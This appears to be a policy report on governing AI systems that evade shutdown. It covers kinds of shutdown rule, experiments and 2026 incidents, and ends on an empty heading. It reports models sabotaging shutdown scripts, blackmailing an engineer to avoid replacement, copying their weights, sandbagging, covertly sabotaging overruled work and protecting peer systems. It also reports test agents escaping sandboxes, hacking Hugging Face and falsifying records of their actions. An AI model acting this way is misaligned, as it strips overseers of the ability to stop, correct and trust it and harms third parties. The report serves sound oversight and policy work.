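# Governance responses to AI systems that evade shutdown: rules, company commitments and standards proposed so far

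## What does it mean for an AI system to evade shutdown, and what can a rule about it require?

Rules on shutting down AI systems are a small and recent part of AI governance. They cover whether anyone can stop a running model and who may order it stopped. For years the subject was mostly theoretical. Then researchers found in experiments that some models interfered with attempts to switch them off, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politicians in Washington, Sacramento and London now talk about a "kill switch".

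That phrase conflates shutdown capability, the technical and organisational ability to stop a system, with shutdown authority, the legal right to decide that it must stop. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery from escalators to AI agents, Perez (2026) argues that the image of a switch hides most of what stopping a system involves. Somebody has to decide who may press the switch, on what evidence, and who is responsible for a stop that comes too late or should never have happened.

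### How a frontier model runs

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set by training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Engineers call this inference, and it means that chips use the weights to turn input text into new text. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for pulling back models already in use, notes that large models need many specialised chips at once, so most large deployments are in data centres owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Chatbot users don't have the weights. Their questions go to the data centre and the answers come back, so the company can end the service by closing the connection.

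The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes agentic AI as generative AI joined to software systems so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in. In practice, an ordinary program sends the model a task, and the model returns text requesting an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. The program carries out the request, sends the result back to the model and repeats the process. The program, rather than the model, holds the credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that open an email account or a database.

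Perez concludes from this that text in which a model refuses to stop has no effect unless the surrounding program executes it. That program is conventional software, which an operator can cut off by revoking a credential or severing a connection, whatever the model outputs. A real deployment has several such programs, and they may run in different places under different owners. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises organisations to separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the inference service where they can, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. If a stop control sits on the same machine as the agent, with the same permissions, the agent could disable it.

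### What "shutting down" can mean

The word covers steps of very different sizes, which the table lists roughly from smallest to largest. "Developer" means the company that trained the model, and "deployer" means the business that uses it.

| Step | What it stops | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| End one agent's run | A single task in progress | Whoever operates the agent's program, usually the deployer |
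| Revoke its credentials | The agent's access to particular services; the model can still produce requests | The deployer, or the service that issued the credentials |
| Block an account | All use by one customer or group | The developer; a cloud company, for customers who rent its chips |
| Throttle | Nothing outright; it caps prompts, tool calls or computing power per hour | The developer; the cloud company, for computing power |
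| Stop all inference | Every copy that the company runs, including internal ones | The developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model |
| Withdraw the model | Access for customers and the public | The developer |
| Cut power to a data centre | Everything on the affected machines, including other customers' work | The data centre's operator |

O'Brien and colleagues list finer steps in between, such as filtering outputs or barring a model from using tools, and suggest that developers combine them to suit the threat. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, takes up this idea. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. One measure is moving whatever depends on the model to a backup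 or an earlier version.

Steps short of full withdrawal are useful because pulling a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could itself do serious harm. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days, but hardly anything depended on either by then, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. A company that can't restrict a model for only some users may have to withdraw it entirely. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

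The order of the steps is only rough. Withdrawing a model from the market affects more people than ending one agent's run, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents of July 2026, which were running in an internal test. A large service runs in many data centres with backup systems, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) explains, so cutting power to one of them may not shut it down. None of the steps deletes the model's weights. Deletion is a separate decision, and the House bill would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights.

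Stopping an agent also may not undo what it has already done. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, and ending the agent's run may not cancel the payment. Somebody still has to find out which instructions the agent sent and which of them other systems are still carrying out. When a system is spread over several companies, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of it, but Perez finds that none of them can stop all of it.

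### Three different problems

People use "evading shutdown" for at least three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Shutdown resistance occurs when a model's behaviour hinders someone's attempt to stop it. Perez collects rates ranging from about 16% in Chen and colleagues' benchmark of benign scenarios to 97% of runs for some models in Schlatter and colleagues' engineered tests. The term does not imply a motive. According to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, objects to words such as "escape" and blames the July break-in on a badly engineered test environment. He may well be right about that case. A rule on stopping does not have to settle the argument, because the operator faces a failed stop command either way. The cause matters afterwards, when engineers decide what to repair.

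Concealment can prevent a shutdown even when the off switch works, because the person who could order one never sees the evidence for it. A model's outputs may misreport what an agent has done, or a model may deliberately score low on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Something similar can happen without concealment when an agent drifts out of bounds through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Drift seems easier to address than concealment. Perez cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they occurred.

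The remaining problem is that copies of a model can run elsewhere without the model doing anything. The developer may have published the weights, which makes it an open-weight model, or a thief may have taken them. TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* reports that the UK Cabinet Office rejected a national kill switch on the grounds that blocking a model in Britain would not stop others from hosting it abroad. An agent that copied its own weights to another machine would combine this problem with shutdown resistance. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as one form of "loss-of-control scenario". Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. It can arise from any of the three problems, and each law draws its boundaries differently.

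### Four kinds of rule

A rule on shutdown capability requires a company to be able to stop its system. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure. The NCSC also tells organisations that use agents to keep an emergency shutdown capability, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI laboratories already have ways to shut their systems down but that lawmakers may need to make them mandatory, as The Indian Express reports. If he is right, much of what a rule adds is an outside check that the shutdown mechanism works. Capability rules can address shutdown resistance if the agent cannot alter the control. They do little about concealment, and they apply only to machines that the company controls.

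Shutdown authority is the right to decide on a stop or to order one. Some evidence suggests that its absence matters in its own right. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found 632 in which a stop was possible but absent. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these, and technology in the other 126. Among agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. These figures should be read with care, since most of the incidents did not involve agents and the coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention. Still, the split suggests that a power to order a stop would help a great deal with a biased scoring tool but much less with an agent that nobody has the means to halt.

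Authority to order a shutdown also requires a way to prove who holds it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger using the owner's display name told it to. An order adds nothing against a system that resists shutdown unless the recipient can carry it out. Authority is the most useful of the four kinds of rule against copies, because a law can authorize orders to cloud companies and other holders of the weights as well as to the developer. That authority doesn't extend abroad unless other governments cooperate.

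Thresholds for the model's own behaviour apply earlier. Companies set them in advance, and must add safeguards or hold a model back if testing shows, for example, that it deceives its overseers or resists correction. Most appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which companies publish such triggers. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also undertake to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks they themselves judge unacceptable. Thresholds are the main tool against concealment because they give a company a reason to look for it, but they depend on test results that are unreliable if the model sandbags. They can also prevent the problem of copies by keeping a company from publishing a model's weights, but they cannot contain a model whose weights are already public.

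Incident reporting rules require a company to tell an authority what went wrong. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, cover a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, where this materially increases catastrophic risk. A report does not stop a model by itself, and a company can only report what someone has noticed. But a report can give a regulator a reason to order a stop, if it has that power, and other companies can check their own models for the same behaviour. After a theft of weights, a prompt report might be the only warning that cloud companies get.

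### One model, two hosts

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on its own cloud, and the agent begins to change files on a system outside its task. An engineer issues a command to end the run. If the agent's earlier actions have interfered with that command, the engineer can revoke the agent's credentials, so that other systems reject its requests, or cut its connection to the inference service, so that the service receives no more requests from it. Gulf News reports that the NCSC recommends planning for the need to cut this connection, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough. If other customers' agents behave in the same way, the developer can throttle or withdraw the model, and as a last resort the operator can power down the machines. Every step in the table is available in this case, but the developer would still have to clean up the changed files, and might not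 have noticed the changes in the first place.

If somebody else has a copy of the same weights and runs the same kind of agent on chips rented from a cloud company abroad, the developer cannot end the run, throttle the model or stop its inference, because none of this passes through the developer's machines. Blocking the person's account with the developer does not affect the copy. Neither does withdrawing the model, though it stops new customers from signing up. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call their whole list of measures largely unenforceable for open-source models.

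An email provider or bank can still revoke the credentials it issued to the agent. The foreign cloud company can close the customer's account and switch off the rented machines. Web hosts take down illegal shops in a similar way, even when the owners remain anonymous. But someone first has to trace the agent to the cloud company. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using the agent's internet address, and describes the shutdown itself as fairly straightforward as long as the system stays inside data centres.

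Somebody also needs the authority to require it. The draft U.S. House bill covers companies that offer a model to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A person who runs a private copy falls outside this definition, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the definition by rule.

If the holder runs ten copies with ten cloud companies, the tracing and the orders have to succeed for all ten. For now, there are fairly few places to look, because the models need specialised chips, mostly in large clusters that few can afford. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes this point about open-weight models, and also warns that developers are working on inference spread across many small computers with no central host. If that became practical for frontier models, there might be no single operator to receive the order.

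## What have experiments shown about AI models resisting shutdown?

In the coding agent example above, the agent's earlier actions interfered with the command that should have ended its run. Until 2025, researchers had hardly measured how readily real models do this. The experiments that followed put the subject on the policy agenda, but researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

### Palisade Research's shutdown tests

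Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, published its first results in May 2025. It gave each model basic maths problems to solve on a computer. After the third problem, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next one. Palisade had instructed the model to allow this. It ran the test 100 times per model. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, while the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied every time.

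The rates rose when Palisade left the instruction out. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, apparently in this version of the test. If so, removing one sentence from the prompt raised o3's rate from 7% to 79%.

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade then extended the work to thirteen models. According to the philosopher Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when the prompt did not ask them to accept it. Asking them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above every other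 instruction.

Where the instruction appears also seems to matter. Developers usually put standing rules in a system prompt, which a model should prioritize over user messages. News Ghana reports that Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of runs when the request to comply was in the system prompt, slightly more than the 92.6% with no such request.

In December 2025 Palisade moved its experiments from a simulated computer to a robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports some resistance there too, although the robot's instructions allowed it to shut down. This is weak evidence of how often models resist shutdown, but it suggests that the resistance doesn't depend on maths problems.

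### Anthropic's replacement tests

In May 2025, Anthropic described a different kind of test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report published with the model. Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, Anthropic also asked the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values.

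Anthropic had built the scenario so that Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When other options were available, the model strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called extreme actions such as blackmail rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in its earlier models. In a few runs, the model made unauthorised copies of its weights within a fictional scenario, generally when the alternative was retraining for clearly harmful purposes. Anthropic considered its security sufficient to prevent a real incident of this kind.

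In June 2025 Anthropic ran the blackmail test on other companies' models. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In an even more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the models had the chance to let a company executive die.

The models in Palisade's experiments faced a technical shutdown process, while those in Anthropic's put pressure on the person in charge of it. The blackmail results therefore matter for the authority to shut a model down as well as the technical ability to do so, because a working off switch does not help much if the person entitled to use it gives in to a threat.

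### What has changed in newer models

Anthropic has since trained its models not to blackmail, and its own tests suggest that the training worked. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a blackmail rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

Some of those scores deserve less trust than others, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 then had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. A regulator who looked only at the blackmail scores would have missed this difference between the two models.

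Other experiments in 2026 looked for milder forms of the behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by asking them whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system, but recommended the switch when it played the successor, so a model that gave the same advice in both roles would score 0%.

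Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and the chat version of the newer GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%, so newer versions aren't reliably better. The models only gave advice in this benchmark, and none faced a shutdown it could hinder.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act when their work could lead to another AI system's shutdown. Each model had to assess the other system or handle its files. All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the other system without being told to, at rates as high as 99%. The models also protected themselves more when another system was present.

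*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) retested five of those models and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. For Gemini 3 Flash, the results differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues reran their unchanged set-up on that model and also got different numbers, possibly because Google had changed something behind the interface. So a published rate for a hosted model can go out of date without the provider announcing a new version.

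Of the 2025 results, Palisade's are the hardest to apply to current models, because developers have since replaced the models it tested and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the flagship models of late 2026. The blackmail rates no longer describe Claude, and Anthropic's improvements are not evidence about other companies' models. It still seems true that some models, in some set-ups, act to keep themselves or another system running. But the rate varies so much with the model and the wording that a single figure for "AI models" would mean little.

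### Rival explanations

Perhaps the models in Palisade's test were simply finishing the job. The prompt told them to solve a list of problems, and a shutdown halfway would have prevented it. Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising for this reason. A team at Google DeepMind examined the idea in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, using a similar environment. It ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

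| What the model was told | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Partway through, that its next request would trigger a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice and a request to comply | 84% |
| That shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

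The models stopped resisting shutdown when they had no unfinished task, or when the team kept the task but stated which instruction took priority. In the second case, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. It saw a risk of harm that neither the user nor the model intends, and did not claim that its clearer wording would work everywhere.

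The 84% figure looks worse than Gemini's clean record in Palisade's first test, at least partly because the two groups counted differently. Google DeepMind treated anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only explored its environment first, whereas Palisade counted successful sabotage.

Palisade's own clarified prompts did not remove the resistance completely. Google DeepMind found that they worked less well than its own prompts, and took this as further evidence of how sensitive models are to wording. That may be right, but some of Palisade's prompts were fairly clear. They asked the model to allow the shutdown, and Grok 4 still resisted in most runs after Palisade added that interrupting the task was acceptable. Thorstad replies that this problem is largely confined to one model. He also notes that no run involved significant harm and that a single task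 is a poor basis for broad conclusions.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that explicit instructions can suppress one unwanted behaviour at a time, but the underlying reasoning may remain, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. One of the investigators replied that a model might resist because shutdown would stop its current task, or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first explanation accounted for all the results. He considered the second possible but thought this experiment provided no evidence for it. The commenter thought the distinction was unnecessary, since a model that concludes in each new task that it should stay on would cause the same trouble. He also expected this reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

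This disagreement affects which remedy would work. If the problem is the order of instructions, a developer can fix much of it with a better prompt. If the commenter is right, developers have to repeat the fix for every new situation, and they will eventually miss one.

Some models may also have recognised the test as a test. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without advance notice, it raised the possibility in its written reasoning that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after advance notice, but Gemini raised this possibility in 89% of them. Tests could therefore overstate resistance in ordinary work, or understate it if a model behaves better when the scenario looks like an evaluation.

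Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation of the blackmail that is close to role-play. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chat without tools, so it prepared the model poorly for acting as an agent. They suggest that in a dramatic scenario, the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned from its original training text, many of them probably from science fiction. They tested this by changing the training. In one experiment, adding documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

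That is better evidence of a cause than a model's written reasoning, because the researchers altered the suspected cause and the behaviour changed. But the evidence comes from the developer and covers only its own models.

Duke University's *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026) reports similar explanations for the peer results without settling on a cause. Models may absorb human patterns of loyalty from their training text, or they may apply a rule against causing harm to the deletion of another system. The replication fits the second explanation fairly well, because models protected a human employee who might lose their job about as much as they protected an AI system.

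A learned preference for continuing to run is the most worrying possibility and the hardest to demonstrate. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that more training on human ratings made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown in questionnaires, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). Palisade also suspected that resistance came from the way developers train their models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. In Palisade's later tests, models resisted more often when the prompt included "you will never run again", as TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports.

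A preference for survival would produce that last result, but it fits less well with Google DeepMind's finding that the threat of a wipe made no difference once the instructions were clear. The two-role benchmark is also inconclusive, because a model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would get a high self-preservation rate without any preference for staying on. More reasoning before the answer lowered the rate, from 77% to 33% between two versions of one Qwen model, which looks more like careless advocacy than a firm goal.

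The unfinished task and the unclear priority of instructions seem to explain most of the shutdown resistance Palisade measured, with Grok 4 as the main exception. Role-play is the best-supported explanation for the blackmail. The models could still have a mild preference for continuing in either case, and Google DeepMind acknowledges this possibility in its own experiment.

### Deception of overseers

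Several laws cover both shutdown and deception of overseers. As with shutdown resistance, the high rates of deception come from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 at Anthropic's request. It found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had studied before, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. The model could also deliberately underperform when it found that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

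Anthropic attributed the results largely to a fault that made that version too ready to follow harmful system prompts. In most of its scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal above all else. Anthropic found no systematic deception or hidden goals in its own assessments of the final model, but it had no results from Apollo's tests for that model.

Newer models have done better, with an exception. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, placed twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory where human colleagues had overruled each model's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. Models more often interfered without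 permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because the researchers were looking for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Awareness of the test doesn't explain much of Gemini's result. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that it might be in an evaluation, and in 4 of the other 8.

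Training can also change the form that such behaviour takes without reducing the total. *Peer preservation in LLMs* followed an open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misbehaviour stayed between 15% and 18%, but unauthorised copying of weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A test that measured only copying would therefore have shown a large improvement, though this result comes from a single small model.

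### What a rule can take from these results

None of these experiments measures how often models resist shutdown in real use. Researchers chose scenarios likely to produce the behaviour, and sometimes removed the harmless alternatives, so a legislator who quotes the 84% as the risk of blackmail in the office is misusing it. Evidence from real use consists mostly of single cases, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In another case, reported in IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, an internal OpenAI model considered restarting itself after a planned shutdown and then dropped the idea. Nobody has published how many ordinary shutdowns took place, so these cases can't be used to calculate a rate.

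The results justify requiring operators to prepare for a stop command that fails. Several models from different developers have hindered a shutdown in tests, and asking them not to did not always prevent it. Operators should have a way to stop the system that works regardless of the model's output.

A duty to test for shutdown resistance also makes sense, but the rule would have to specify the test conditions. The developer should have to disclose the wording and position of the instructions, the definition of a failure and the number of runs. By the method that Lynch and colleagues use for their 95% intervals, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%, and 1,000 such runs with a rate of up to about 0.4%. At that lower rate, a company that stops its agents 10,000 times a day could still have almost 40 failures daily, and even this estimate assumes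 that real work resembles the test.

A fixed pass mark on a published test would be much weaker, because developers can train for the test, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Company thresholds that rely on such tests have the same weakness. Kutasov and colleagues now keep the blackmail scenarios out of training so the scores stay informative, and a regulator could also keep some of its test scenarios secret.

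## What happened when AI agents exceeded their limits in 2026, and how were they stopped?

In the experiments, researchers told a model that it was about to be shut down and recorded what it did. In the main incidents of 2026, nobody gave a stop command until the agents had reached systems they had no permission to use. The people in charge either did not know what was happening or did not think it serious enough to intervene.

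### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of the July break-in. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, not intended for release, which accounted for most of the activity.

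The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May, some had used that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around the same time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept using those rights until the server failed on 4 July.

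OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 10 and 13 July they collected Hugging Face credentials exposed online and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

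OpenAI asked for an outside assessment from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. The investigators found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, but described the falsification as small-scale.

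That is a form of concealment, but it was aimed mostly at the test's automatic scoring. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

Hugging Face itself stopped the attack on its systems. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Ten days later, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained to OpenAI that it had apparently failed to detect or disrupt the activity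 in real time.

The agents inside OpenAI's network were still running at that point. An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led responders to them, and the responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of another machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Agents running on a different internal model had also regained administrator rights that day, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

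OpenAI's timeline records no agent resisting shutdown once responders moved to end the runs. Staff failed to notice the activity, and on 27 June they had seen part of it but misjudged it and let it continue. However, the evidence about the stop itself comes only from OpenAI. The company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of the investigators' report gives a longer period, 26 June to 13 July, but that still ends six days before OpenAI stopped anything.

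Shutting down the model also took longer than ending the test runs. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked the weights. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A company with a working stop command can still miss a copy if it doesn't know everywhere the model is running.

### Why the agents did it, and whether OpenAI could have caught them

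OpenAI says the models were trying to finish the job, which is also how Google DeepMind explains shutdown resistance. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding models for similar shortcuts.

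The surrounding instructions also seem to matter. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and software used in OpenAI's products. These results are preliminary, and they come from the company whose products they make look safer. They also offer little reassurance about research settings, where OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards and where this incident happened.

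OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which relies partly on automated review of a model's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company got this figure by replaying the incident in October. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what it was looking for. Earlier alerts would also have helped only if somebody had acted on them, which the on-call staff did not do in June.

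OpenAI's own employees may also have warned it. In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote that two employees had told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so Constantin's account is third-hand. If it is accurate, part of OpenAI's problem was that it put speed ahead of monitoring, which a better monitoring tool would not fix.

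### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. Anthropic did not know about the breaches when they happened, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the misconfigured tests back to April, three to four months before the disclosure. Nobody could have told the agents to stop while Anthropic was unaware of what they were doing, so these cases are not evidence of shutdown resistance.

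The full count may be higher than three. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment. Anthropic did not address the question, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal took place in June and became public about three months later, in September. These dates do not show when anyone noticed the incident or whether an agent resisted being stopped.

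OpenAI has described two cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considered unsanctioned during the institute's tests. In one, the model used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone. It came down only when the evaluation ended. This was another case of a model exceeding its limits while pursuing its task, rather than resisting a stop command.

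The incident of 20 September is the closest of these to a failed shutdown. A configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access during training, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. An automatic system should then have ended the run but failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. A later review found earlier attempts of the same kind that the monitoring had missed.

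Forkast quotes OpenAI on the manual stop, but Forkast is not a very reliable source. For example, it reported "thousands" of agents in the July attack, while the outside investigators counted about 1,200. If Forkast's September timings are right, somebody noticed the incident quickly, but the shutdown capability still failed. Nothing in OpenAI's quoted account suggests that the model caused the failure. OpenAI disclosed the incident within six days, much faster than Anthropic had disclosed its breaches.

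| Incident | Time until the company or tester noticed | Time until disclosure | Shutdown resistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | About a week after the attack ended, although earlier alerts had shown part of the activity | 8 days after the attack ended | None in OpenAI's timeline |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | Not during the breaches | Three to four months after the earliest tests | No stop command to resist |
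| OpenAI training run, 20 September | 15 minutes | Within 6 days | None described; the automatic stop failed |

These cases are only part of the total. Reuters reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. According to MeriTalk, lawmakers have also pointed to Meta's disclosure that agents left a test environment and hacked another organisation.

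The lack of observed resistance is reassuring only to the extent that companies can see what their agents do. In October METR and Redwood published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters does not report that any agent did so. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

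### OpenAI's stopping procedure

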